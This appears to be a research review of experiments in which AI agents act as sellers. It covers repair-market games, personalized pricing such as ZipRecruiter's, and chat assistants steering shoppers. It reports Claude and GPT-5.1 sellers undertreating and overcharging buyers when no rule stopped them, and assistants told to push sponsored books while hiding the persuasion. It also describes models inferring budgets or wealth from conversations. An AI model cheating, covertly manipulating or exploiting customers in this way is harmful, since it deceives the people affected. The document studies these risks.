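In the first set of markets, Claude played all eight roles. Every buyer bought when there was liability, but without it no buyer in any simulation went to a seller, with or without verifiability. Buyers expected fraud, and the sellers' prices were too high to make up for the risk. The buyers' expectations were mostly correct. When told to maximize its own payoff, Claude always undertreated and overcharged if no rule stopped it, and it also tended to cheat when it had no stated objective.

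A single sentence in the instructions could reverse this. When Erlei told the sellers that their only objective was to maximize the total payoff of both players, they treated buyers honestly in markets with no rules. The buyers still stayed away because they couldn't see the instruction. Erlei also ran an experiment in which buyers could see it, which bears on disclosure rules. Under liability, sellers given the same instruction overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging leaves the total payoff unchanged, so an instruction to maximize that total does not discourage it. A shop that wants an honest agent therefore has to specify the kind of honesty it wants.

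The second set of markets had human buyers, about 200 for each version of the AI seller. Erlei told them the seller was an AI that made its own decisions and earned money for another person. The AI was instructed to care only about that person's payoff. For comparison, Erlei also ran markets with human experts, who were much more honest than the students in 2011. Only 15 to 20% chose to overcharge, and around 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four buyers.

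The table shows total earnings in points for groups of four buyers and four experts. If all four buyers stay out, they earn a total of 6.4 points.

| Rule | Theory: buyers / experts | Human experts: buyers / experts | Claude as expert: buyers / experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 4 | 7.4 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 |
| Verifiability | 20 / 4 | 8.6 / 3.2 | 5.2 / 4.1 |
| Liability | 20 / 4 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 7.6 / 12.4 |

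Without liability, people who could use Claude as their expert ended up worse off than if the market hadn't existed. Claude gave everyone the small treatment, so those who bought from it lost by doing so. After adjusting for a somewhat different mix of big and small problems in the human and AI markets, Erlei estimates that with no rules, buyers lost about 4.5 points per group by facing Claude instead of human experts. The experts gained only 1.2 of those points, and the other 3.3 or so went to no one.

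With no rules, 66% of buyers went to a human expert but only 44% went to Claude. With liability, about 78% bought whether the expert was human or Claude. This suggests that buyers were sensibly avoiding an AI that was free to cheat them, rather than AI in general.

Even under liability, where Claude had to solve every problem, it took more of the money by charging 8 points for everything, which left buyers with 2 each. In theory, competition should have pushed the price down to 5, but all four sellers were copies of one model and set the same price, so none undercut the others. The same might happen with four garages that rent their agents from the same company.

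The most worrying result came from a version of Claude that had seen 300 records of human buyers choosing among human sellers. Under verifiability, it set its prices at 4 and 8, as many human experts do. These equal markups attracted 67% of buyers, the same share as human experts attracted. Claude then undertreated every buyer with a big problem, although it gained nothing from this. It had learned the prices that attract customers but not the honesty that usually goes with them. Training on sales conversations could have the same effect on a commercial agent such as Javo.

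Training data can also help buyers by accident. A version of the AI expert trained on 300 simulated markets between AIs charged only 6 points under liability, and its buyers did better than buyers who dealt with human experts. The seller would presumably correct this.

These results may not fully apply to commercial sales agents, partly because of the instructions the model received. It was playing a game between parties identified only as "Player A" and "Player B", with a reminder that there would be no future visits and that it had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem. A model that cheats Player B might still refuse to tell a driver that her good brake discs are dangerous. In the markets with human buyers, Erlei did tell Claude that real people would gain or lose money, and it cheated them anyway. But Claude only had to pick a treatment and a price from a menu and never had to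 lie in words, whereas a repair shop's agent has to write to the driver and explain.

### GPT-5.1 on both sides

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations in March 2026 with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. AI agents played both buyers and sellers, so the experiment did not test how people would respond to the newer model.

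Many results were the same in one-round markets. With no rules, GPT-5.1 sellers planned to undertreat and overcharge every buyer, whether told to maximize their own payoff or given no objective. Buyers stayed away from them. Liability again brought every buyer into the market. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the total payoff removed most of the fraud, though sellers told to be fair still overtreated some buyers.

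The buyers differed more between the two models than the sellers did. Claude's buyers refused every offer made without liability, while GPT-5.1's buyers accepted some and judged offers mainly by price. With verifiability, sellers with no stated objective charged about 4 and 7 points. Those prices favor the small treatment, which leaves the buyer 1 point on average. She would get 1.6 by staying out, but all the buyers bought anyway. Sellers told to maximize the total payoff also attracted buyers, by charging so little that they lost money, which no real shop could sustain.

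Erlei and Meub also let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds. When the sellers were self-interested, prices fell quickly and nearly all buyers took part from the fourth round, but the sellers kept cheating. When buyers couldn't tell sellers apart between rounds, undertreatment was close to 100%, whether sellers were told to be self-interested or given no objective, compared with 73% in the matching experiment with students. On average, about three of the four buyers went to the same seller, so low prices attracted customers, and cheating didn't drive them away.

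Erlei and Meub conclude that fraud becomes entrenched in these markets and that low prices partly make up for it. The evidence for the fraud is strong, but some of the reported income is higher than the design should allow. If sellers undertreat every big problem and half of all problems are big, a group can earn at most 12 points per round on average, yet Erlei and Meub report about 15 for one such market. Small problems may have come up more often there than intended. This discrepancy casts doubt on some of their more surprising findings, including that buyers dealing with self-interested sellers earned far less when they could recognize those sellers.

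The two experiments suggest that the tendency to cheat in this game isn't limited to one old model. Models from two companies, released about a year apart, both cheated without any instruction to be selfish. The experiments also suggest that AI sellers would be more uniform than human sellers, who are a mix of honest and dishonest. Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1's fraud rate was nearly always close to 0 or 100%, depending on the objective in its instructions. If a chain of 500 garages used one agent, the whole chain's honesty might depend on a sentence that one manager wrote.

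### Repeat customers and reviews

The 16-round games may understate how much reputation can deter cheating, because sellers know which round is the last. In theory, everyone expects cheating in round 16, so a seller gains nothing by protecting his reputation in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most garages want their customers to come back, and they never know which visit will be a customer's last.

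In markets with human sellers and no other rules or competition, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting buyers recognize sellers reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% but did not reduce undertreatment. With GPT-5.1 sellers that had no stated objective, it reduced undertreatment only from nearly 100% to 87%. Buyers in both experiments knew only their own history with a seller and had no reviews to read.

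The economist Henry Schneider ran a similar test in real garages, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarize. He told some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and others that he was about to move away. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary, and the prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on unnecessary repairs. But mechanics who thought he might come back charged 37% less for the diagnosis. They apparently competed for regular customers by lowering the part of the bill that customers could judge.

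This fits the logic of credence goods, because customers can only punish fraud that they notice. A customer can detect undertreatment if the brakes still grind after a repair, but is unlikely to detect overtreatment if the unnecessary new discs work perfectly. Reviews should therefore restrain undertreatment more than overtreatment.

The AI experiments provide little evidence about overtreatment, however. In a game with no rules, a seller who wants the higher price can charge it for a small treatment, so he has no reason to spend 4 more points on a big one. Outside the game, a driver can often see whether a part is new, which makes it risky to bill for discs that were never fitted and more attractive to fit unnecessary ones. Companies also use sales agents to sell more, so overtreatment is probably the most worrying kind of fraud, although these experiments test it least.

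Reviews seem to help customers in at least one trade, computer repair. Erlei cites a 2023 field experiment in which online ratings improved customers' outcomes, but customers' own diagnosis of the fault did not. In the laboratory, public information about sellers' past behavior hasn't reliably reduced fraud. One experiment found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed, partly because a good reputation is worth less when profit margins are thin. The low prices in the GPT-5.1 markets would have the same effect.

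Repeat visits can even give experts a reason to cheat. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which a customer whose problem persists can return to the same expert or look for a new one. Suppose a car sometimes fails to start and needs a new engine. A dishonest mechanic could recommend new wiring first, since the driver is more likely to agree to a cheap repair. When the wiring doesn't fix the problem, returning to him is easier than finding someone else, so he sells her the engine as well. In this model, buyers can be worse off when more experts are honest, because buyers become more trusting and the remaining dishonest experts exploit that trust. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that the driver doesn't hold the failed repair against the mechanic. But an AI agent rewarded for sales over a customer's lifetime could learn the same strategy without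 anyone having planned it.

Repeat business therefore protects buyers less than optimists might hope, at least for services they can't judge. But it would be a mistake to assume that real companies would commit fraud at the rates seen in the simulations. A real company also risks lawsuits, press exposure and employees who talk, and its agent leaves a written record of everything it tells customers. None of the experiments included these deterrents.

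### A field test

The undercover studies are a good model for settling the question. Researchers could prepare cars or computers with a known fault and send them to repair shops that have agreed to take part but don't know which customers are fake. For each visit, the researchers would randomly assign an employee, an AI agent with ordinary instructions or an AI agent trained to increase sales to turn the technician's findings into a recommendation and a quote. They would then count needless parts, missing repairs and hours billed but not worked.

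Comparing each quote with the mechanic's notes would show where the fraud began. If the mechanic wrote that the discs were fine and the agent recommended new ones, the agent is at fault. If the notes were already false, even an honest agent would have passed on the false claim. Half the shoppers should say that they are looking for a regular garage, and the trial should run long enough that reviews could affect business. If employees recommended needless work in 28% of visits, as the Swiss dentists did, about 240 visits per group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 40%.

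Companies such as Javo already run much larger trials of their sales agents, but those trials don't detect needless work that customers never notice. If agents trained to sell recommended more needless work than employees did, even to customers who promised to come back, the fear that AI experts will cheat buyers would have much firmer support. If the agents recommended only the work in the mechanic's notes, the cheating in the simulations would look more like a result of the game's design than of the models themselves.

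## Who gains and who loses when each buyer gets a personal price

An honest seller can still charge people different prices for the same thing, which economists call price discrimination. As with the three drivers, this can hurt buyers as a group even when it lowers the price for most of them. The best field evidence, from a company selling to small businesses, fits this pattern, but people who cite it tend to overstate its strength.

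### Three buyers

Suppose a pair of headphones costs a shop $20. Ana would pay up to $100 for them, Ben $70 and Cara $40. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, its best choice is $70, which sells two pairs for a profit of $100. (At $100 it would make $80, and at $40 it would make $60.) Ana gets a surplus of $30, Ben gets none and Cara doesn't buy.

If the shop instead has a good idea of each buyer's limit and quotes Ana $90, Ben $65 and Cara $38, all three buy. The shop's profit rises to $133, while consumer surplus falls from $30 to $17. Ben and Cara face lower prices than before and together gain $7, but Ana loses $20.

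The limiting case is perfect price discrimination, where the shop knows the most each buyer would pay and charges exactly that. Everyone who values the headphones at more than they cost the shop gets a pair, so the outcome is as efficient as it could be, but the shop keeps the entire gain from each sale.

Partial knowledge can help or harm buyers, depending on whom it lets the shop recognize:

| What the shop knows | Prices for Ana / Ben / Cara | Profit | Consumer surplus |
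|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $70 / $70 / $70 | $100 | $30 |
| Only which buyer is Cara | $70 / $70 / $38 | $118 | $32 |
| Only which buyer is Ana | $90 / $70 / $70 | $120 | $10 |
| Roughly what each would pay | $90 / $65 / $38 | $133 | $17 |
| Exactly what each would pay | $100 / $70 / $40 | $150 | $0 |

A shop that can recognize only Cara, perhaps from a student card, makes her better off and harms nobody. If the shop can instead recognize only Ana, perhaps from her expensive phone, Ana pays $20 more and Cara still has no headphones.

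Real sellers also have to guess a buyer's limit, and guessing too high loses the sale. Suppose the shop thinks Cara's limit is equally likely to be $40 or $50. At $50 it would make $30 half the time, or $15 on average, but at $40 it is sure to make $20. It therefore charges $40, and if her limit is $50, she keeps $10. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, relies on this point when it argues that personalized pricing in practice looks like discounts for customers who might otherwise leave.

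### An experiment on employers

ZipRecruiter is a website where employers look for people to hire. In 2015 it charged small employers $99 a month. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) report two randomized experiments they ran with the company.

In the first experiment, ZipRecruiter randomly quoted each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399. The share who bought was 24% at $99 and 11% at $399. Serving another customer costs the company almost nothing, so it could have made much more money by charging more.

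Before seeing a price, each employer had filled in a form about its business and the job. Dubé and Misra turned 12 items from this form into 133 yes-or-no variables. In their model, an employer with characteristics *x* buys at price *p* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*p*))

Here *a*(*x*) reflects how much such an employer wants the service, and *b*(*x*), normally negative, reflects how strongly a higher price deters it. With costs near zero, the best personal price maximizes *p* × P, after allowing for uncertainty about *a* and *b*.

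The best single price was $327. Personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. According to the model, switching from the single price to personal ones would raise revenue per prospective customer by 19%, from $39 to $47. Consumer surplus would fall by 25%, from about $95 to $71, even though 63% of employers would face a price below $327. Customers would lose about $3 for every $1 ZipRecruiter gained. Personal prices brought Cara into the headphone market, but in this model the share of employers who buy stays at about 12%.

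These figures are predictions, and some are shaky. About a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so there was no direct evidence of how employers would react to them. ZipRecruiter's managers refused to go above $499, partly because they feared losing customers' goodwill. With that cap, the predicted gain in profit shrinks to 8% and the predicted loss of consumer surplus to 2%.

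The second experiment tested the capped prices on 5,315 new small employers. ZipRecruiter earned $22.57 per prospective customer at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. Personal prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, close to what the model had predicted. Dubé and Misra estimated an 87% probability that personal prices really were more profitable, which is encouraging for sellers but not conclusive.

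CCIA misleadingly cites this research as showing that more than 60% of individual consumers "actually pay less under personalization". The customers were businesses, and most of those who got a lower quote would not have bought anything. The figure also depends on comparing personal prices with $327, which ZipRecruiter didn't adopt. The company raised its price to $249 instead. The median personal price was $277, so most employers would have faced a higher price under personalization. No employer got a personal price below the original $99. Dubé and Misra reply, reasonably, that ZipRecruiter would eventually have discovered that it was charging too little, so $99 is not a fair comparison either.

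They also checked what would happen if the law restricted the data ZipRecruiter could use. They sorted the form's questions into six groups and tried setting prices with 62 combinations of them. Every combination left customers as a whole worse off than a single price of $327 would, by as much as 30%. But using less data sometimes did more harm. Prices based only on the benefits an employer offered its staff hurt customers more than prices that also used the type of company and the number of jobs. The headphone example shows how this can happen, since buyers are left with less when the shop can recognize only Ana than when it knows roughly what everyone would pay.

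### When customers find out

Dubé and Misra's calculations leave out resentment. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) measured it in a 28-month randomized experiment with more than 50,000 customers. After customers saw the retailer selling a product for less than they had paid, they bought less from that retailer. The effect was largest among its most valuable customers, those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices.

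Average revenue from these customers fell by over $90, and many stopped buying anything from the retailer. Anderson and Simester estimate that this "boycott" cost the company about $155,000 in profit. They found the same pattern at a second company that sold different goods.

The retailer had cut its price over time, which most shoppers consider normal. They might well be angrier to learn that a stranger paid less on the same day because of what the shop knew about each of them. In surveys reported in *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), a majority of consumers called online price discrimination unfair and wanted a ban. A laboratory experiment, *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, found more mixed reactions. Customers were less likely to buy when the seller charged them more than another customer, but more likely to buy when it charged them less. Sellers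 tended to avoid price discrimination when prices were public.

Fear of resentment can restrain a seller only if customers can compare prices. A driver who gets her quote in a private chat has no price tag to check, and she is unlikely to meet another driver who paid $80 less for the same brake pads. A shop might even use the agent to hide the difference, for example by calling the other driver's price a one-time discount.

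### What a conversation gives away

A buyer's reservation price at a shop is the most she will pay there. It is the smallest of three amounts: what the product is worth to her (*v*), the most she can spend (*m*), and another shop's price plus what she would pay to avoid the time and trouble of going there (*q* + *h*).

The driver with the grinding brakes might value the repair at $600. Another shop would do it for $450, but going there would take a morning, which she values at $60, so she will pay at most $510. If she writes that she needs the car tomorrow, and the shop knows its rival has no free slots until Thursday, her limit rises to $600. If she says she can't spend more than $500 this month, it drops to $500. None of these facts was on ZipRecruiter's form, but drivers mention such things without being asked.

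The benchmark study *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) treats bargaining as a form of price discrimination. The most successful AI sellers in its tests opened far above cost and came down over several rounds, so buyers who resisted harder paid less. Buyers who conceded quickly revealed how much they were willing to pay.

Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a language model can estimate a buyer's spending limit from a conversation. They assigned each of six shoppers a limit between $50 and $500. They gave an AI buyer a description of the shopper, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with thousands of dollars' worth of equipment, but not the limit. The buyer then discussed headphones with an AI seller, which also didn't know the limit and was told not to bring up budget. Another copy of the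 model then read the conversation and estimated the limit.

On average, the estimate of the buyer's limit rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar in the actual limit, and 58% of estimates were within 25% of it. When the researchers removed every mention of the shopper's job, hobbies and finances from the transcripts, the estimate still rose by $0.93 per dollar. The remaining clues were in how the buyer shopped. The student's agent kept asking whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about sound formats. In a separate test, where the buyer received only a dollar budget and an instruction to keep it secret, with no description, the estimate rose by only $0.21 per dollar. A buyer who keeps quiet about her budget may therefore be less protected than she thinks if everything else she writes suggests it.

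An important weakness of the study is that its shoppers were simulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the reader, so the experiment mainly shows that the model can recognize a type of person it has just played. Real graduate students vary much more. Even in this setting, the average estimate of the student's limit was $88 when the actual limit was $50, so a shop that charged $88 would have lost the sale.

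Language models also respond to signs of wealth when nobody asks them to. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) tested 13 models as personal assistants that could read an invented user's profile or emails. All users made the same requests and could choose from the same flights, insurance plans and graduate programs. Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. Some models still showed a gap when users asked for the cheapest option.

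Prices didn't vary in that experiment, and the assistants worked for the buyers. A rich traveler may also be glad to hear about business class. But the models could infer who was rich from emails unrelated to the purchase, and a seller's agent could use the same clues to set a price. Hiding some of the clues didn't reliably help. When the researchers blocked information about users' jobs, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew by 40%, because the model relied more on information about their finances.

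Turning such clues into profit is harder, at least for models without special training. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), three Chinese models sold optional extras for a Mercedes to 7,500 simulated buyers. The models could see each buyer's age and income bracket but not the most that buyer would pay. They closed over 99% of the deals, almost always with their first offer, because their prices were too low. The best model made an average profit of $6,749. A simple rule that opened at 2.2 times the list price and gradually came down lost more than a quarter of the deals but averaged $14,774. A longer explanation of the task made one model price even more cautiously.

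This is some comfort to buyers, though perhaps not for long. Instead of letting the language model choose the price, a shop could have it pick out clues about urgency and budget and pass them to a separate pricing program like ZipRecruiter's. None of these experiments tried that combination or involved human buyers, so they don't show that AI agents can already tailor prices accurately to individual buyers.

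A sales agent can also vary the product along with the price. In the benchmark *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), AI merchants assemble a different package for each customer, such as one with a longer warranty and slower shipping. The study distinguishes this from charging people according to who they are, because each customer gets a different product and can still take a rival's offer. That distinction holds as long as every customer can ask for the cheaper package. If a repair shop's agent mentions basic brake pads only to drivers who sound poor, the other drivers are in much the same position as Ana.

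### What companies are known to do

Owens (2026) testified to the US Senate that surveillance pricing is an opaque and manipulative strategy that drives up the cost of everyday necessities. The public evidence that it is opaque is stronger than the evidence that it raises these costs.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies that help others set prices, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to explain their products. Its staff published early findings in January 2025. The companies whose documents they had reviewed served at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing stores. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, demographics, browsing history and mouse movements. To protect trade secrets, the staff illustrated many of these uses with hypothetical examples. The study therefore showed that such tools had customers, but not how often any store charged two people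 different prices because of their data. Hong (2026) reports in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'* that the agency has since proposed that retailers disclose the practice.

A random price test, such as the one Instacart says it ran, can supply the data for personal prices. ZipRecruiter's first experiment used no personal data to set prices, but it produced the information Dubé and Misra needed to calculate personal ones. A company that records who bought eggs at $4.79 can also calculate personal prices later, whatever it intends now.

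*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the tutoring company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online service depending on where customers lived. Pricing by area is cruder than pricing by person. In 2015, Consumer Reports found that some auto insurers went further by using personal data to predict how likely a customer was to shop around, a practice the insurers called "price optimization" (*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

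Companies tend to deny charging personal prices, but some denials are about a different practice. Walmart said in 2024 that it wouldn't use its new electronic shelf labels to raise prices when demand was high, but a shelf label shows everyone the same price. Delta Air Lines addressed personal pricing directly after its talk of AI-assisted fares caused alarm. It told US senators in August 2025 that it had never used, and did not plan to use, individual prices based on personal data. Outsiders have trouble checking such statements, since each customer sees only one price. Still, it would be unfair to assume that every denial is false. ZipRecruiter chose a single price of $249 even though it had evidence from its own customers that personal prices would probably raise its profits.

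Sellers have had two good reasons to hold back from personal pricing. First, the data often would have added little profit. Dubé and Misra cite economist Benjamin Shiller's estimate that pricing by demographics alone would have raised Netflix's profits by 0.8%. Second, personal prices risk angering customers. AI sales agents could weaken both reasons by learning things that demographics don't reveal and by giving quotes that nobody else sees. So the scarcity of proven cases so far is only modest evidence about what sellers will do next.

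### Rich, desperate, loyal or uninformed

Defenders often say that personal prices help the poor. CCIA argues that price-sensitive customers tend to have lower incomes, so discounts for them make the market fairer. The ZipRecruiter results partly fit this argument. Small companies and those hiring part-time staff were more likely to get a price below $327, and employers offering generous benefits were more likely to get one above it.

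But a high reservation price can also reflect need. A cleaner who will lose her job if she can't drive to work tomorrow might pay up to $600 for a brake repair, while a surgeon with a second car at home might pay only up to $400. A shop that knew this would charge the cleaner more. Her surplus in dollars looks large only because her alternative is losing her job.

This problem also affects the strongest part of Dubé and Misra's case for personal prices. Personal prices lowered total consumer surplus, but Dubé and Misra also tried measures that give extra weight to customers with little surplus. Personal prices scored 1% better than a single price of $327 on one such measure and 39% better on another. These measures favor people who gain little from the purchase, whether or not they are poor. By this standard, the surgeon who hardly needs the repair is worse off than the cleaner who can't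 do without it. At ZipRecruiter, the customers with little surplus were often small companies, so the measures made more sense there than for urgent repairs.

Loyalty is another reason someone might pay more, even when sellers compete. CCIA cites work by the economists Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, who showed how personal prices can strengthen competition. A shop that must charge everyone the same price may not match a rival's offer to one customer, because it would have to cut the price for everyone. With personal prices, it can compete for each customer separately, which tends to push prices down.

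Suppose a second shop opens near the headphone shop, also has a cost of $20, and is willing to sell at that price. Ana, who compares prices all the time, will switch shops if she saves more than $5. Ben will switch only if he saves more than $10, and Cara, who dislikes dealing with strangers, only if she saves more than $15. If the first shop knows all this, it can charge Ana $25, Ben $30 and Cara $35. All three do much better than they did with one shop, and their combined surplus rises to $120. But now Cara, who can least afford the headphones, pays the most, because prices depend only on how reluctant buyers are to leave and no longer on what they can afford. The insurers' "price optimization" worked on the same principle, and a customer who has stayed with her insurer for 20 years may be elderly or busy without being rich.

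Ignorance raises prices in a similar way. A driver who doesn't know that other shops charge $450 may accept $590, and one who wrongly believes that her brakes are about to fail may pay even more. A low quote may not protect her either. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a warning that price-sensitive customers who are also less experienced might more readily accept offers that look fine but are full of hidden charges. The seller could, for example, use a discount on brake pads to sell her the useless brake treatment.

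A pricing program can set prices without identifying which of these reasons applies. At Princeton Review, customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get a higher price, regardless of income. The company probably did not intend this. It may have tried different prices in different places and kept the higher ones where people kept buying. An AI sales agent that learns from its own sales could do the same with anything customers tell it. A customer who says "I need the car tomorrow" would then get a higher quote, whether they are a cleaner or a surgeon.

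## How far a conversational agent can steer a purchase

A sales agent that has no control over prices can still cost buyers money by changing what they buy. In the best experiment so far, AI assistants moved about a third of shoppers to a different product, and most people didn't notice. But the products were e-books that cost a few dollars, and few shoppers gave theirs up after learning about the steering. There is much less evidence about expensive or harmful products, where steering would matter most.

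### An experiment with e-books

Salvi and colleagues built an online bookshop with 5,495 real Kindle titles priced from $2.99 to $10, and secretly designated a random fifth of them as sponsored. The shop's chat assistant ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each of its searches returned the five books that best matched the reader's request, one of them sponsored. Because sponsorship was unrelated to quality, a reader unaffected by it would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

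| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

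Talking to an assistant made little difference by itself, since the gap between the search page and the neutral chat could easily be due to chance. The instruction to persuade added 34 points. In other words, about one reader in three chose a sponsored book who would otherwise have chosen something else. The five models did not differ significantly. (A "Sponsored" label and a warning barely weakened the effect.)

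The detection score is the average share of each reader's suspicions that were correct, counting zero for anyone who suspected nothing. Most readers scored zero, since only 22% of those who faced open persuasion reported any bias, and only 15% did when the assistant hid it. Readers who did become suspicious were usually right about which books the assistant was pushing, so detection failed mainly because most readers suspected nothing.

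The assistant sold fewer sponsored books per conversation when it hid its persuasion, because it had to tone down its pitch. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book was still 14 percentage points higher than with the neutral chat. A shop that depends on returning customers might prefer this version because it gives them less reason to leave.

### Faint praise for the alternatives

To find out how the assistants did it, Salvi and colleagues read a sample of conversations and sorted what they found into eleven strategies. Six of them build a book up:

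- enthusiastic or emotional language
- appeals to the book's popularity
- links to the reader's own tastes
- plausible praise that nothing in the catalog supports
- outright false praise
- presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality

The other five strategies make a book sound less appealing, through caveats, flat descriptions, unfavorable comparisons, unsupported criticism or false criticism. The researchers then used three language models to look for these strategies in all 1,207 conversations with a persuasive assistant, and counted a strategy only when all three models detected it.

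When the assistants persuaded openly, enthusiastic language was 96 percentage points more common in their descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common, unsupported praise 43 points, and outright false praise only 3 points. The assistants attached caveats to the other books far more often and frequently described them in a flat sentence or two.

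How the assistants described the other books seems to have mattered most. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly, and both predicted the choice better than any form of praise. This is only a correlation, because the assistants chose their own tactics and may have hedged more with readers who were already easy to persuade. If these tactics did influence the choices, a rule against false claims would miss most of the steering. Without saying anything untrue, a repair shop's agent could explain at length why premium brake pads suit a driver who carries children and call the cheaper ones "a basic option".

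An agent can also steer a buyer through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. Suppose a shop earns more on a light laptop with a poor battery. Its agent could ask how often the buyer carries her laptop and never ask how long she works away from a socket. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this idea on simulated shoppers. The experimenter invented their preferences, so the results don't measure how much real buyers would lose. There is also no evidence yet that shops do this.

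### Did readers want the books?

After choosing, each reader could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the share did not differ significantly between versions of the shop. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created real conviction, because readers who had only gone along with a pushy assistant should have been quick to take the dollar.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Among readers who had faced a persuasive assistant, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most stood by their choice. (They never received the books. Because of a logistical problem that came up later, the researchers paid them the retail price instead.)

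This is weak evidence that steering did no harm. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of readers gave theirs up for $1, so most can't have cared much which book they got. The comparison could also miss harm to a minority. Suppose that, because of steering, only 20% of the third of readers who switched books kept their choice, instead of 35%. The overall share of readers keeping their book would fall by just 5 points, and with about 400 readers per version, a difference that small could easily go undetected.

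A more basic problem is that a reader who turns down $1 shows only that her book is worth more than $1 to her, not that it is as good as the one she would have picked without the assistant's caveats. A better test would have been to show her the other four books again with neutral descriptions and let her swap.

The debriefing could also overstate the harm, because people dislike learning that someone has manipulated them, and some may have given up a book they would have enjoyed. These results don't rule out harm, but the average harm was probably small, since all five books fit the request and cost about the same.

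### Selling more instead of selling something else

In the bookshop, sponsored books gained sales only by taking them from other books. A shop that runs its own agent cares more about total sales. The agent can raise these by answering a question that was keeping a customer from buying, which helps her, or by talking her into buying something she would be better off without.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2023 trial on a large international shopping platform, covering 44,614 customers who had asked a question before buying. Two-thirds of them reached an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic notice that no one was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. About 7.3% of its customers bought something, compared with 6% of the others, and those who bought didn't spend significantly more. Return rates didn't change significantly,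 and ratings improved slightly.

Most of this gain seems to come from having any agent, human or AI, available to answer customers, because the chatbot did about as well as human agents in a separate comparison. Fang and colleagues had no access to the conversations, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from information and how much from persuasion, and they warn that higher sales don't necessarily leave customers better off. Across the platform's uses of AI, newer and less active customers responded most, perhaps because they had the most to learn or were the easiest to persuade.

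Another trial on the same platform points toward information. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2.1% and cut the return rate by 3.9%, which makes sense if buyers had a better idea of what they were getting. (One of the five researchers worked for the platform, and two others were consultants to it.)

Tannenbaum, whose company sells Javo, the agent he tested, reports similar results from his trial on 100 websites. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, although only 8% of visitors wrote to it. On 20 sites with staffed chat, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo bought, booked or left their details, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with an employee. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with an employee.

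Customers didn't seem to regret the extra purchases. They returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without an agent, and complaints fell from 0.20 to 0.18 per 1,000 visitors. Javo's extra sales made up about one order in fourteen. If customers had returned those orders twice as often as others, the overall return rate would have risen by about 0.3 points, which would probably have been visible in a trial this large. Human auditors found pressure tactics, such as false claims of scarcity, in only 0.01% of Javo's messages. Javo asked about customers' needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the general-purpose model.

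Some of Tannenbaum's figures are hard to reconcile, however. Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the general-purpose model, which implies that the general-purpose model earned about 6% less than no agent. That is odd given how well a 2023 chatbot did in Fang and colleagues' trial.

The 16.9% difference is also surprisingly large. Visitors saw the same chat window until they wrote their first message, so the whole difference must come from the 8% who chatted. Their rate of purchases, bookings and leads was 21.6% higher with Javo. Unless those who chatted with Javo also bought much more expensive things, visitors who chatted would have to account for over three-quarters of the sites' revenue. Wide margins of error make both problems less serious, but Tannenbaum claims no independent statistical review. An outside team should repeat the trial before anyone relies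 on the exact numbers.

### Persuasion outside shops

Studies of persuasion in general give very different impressions of what AI can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views on political issues by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

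In the experiment closest to selling, participants had a text conversation and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

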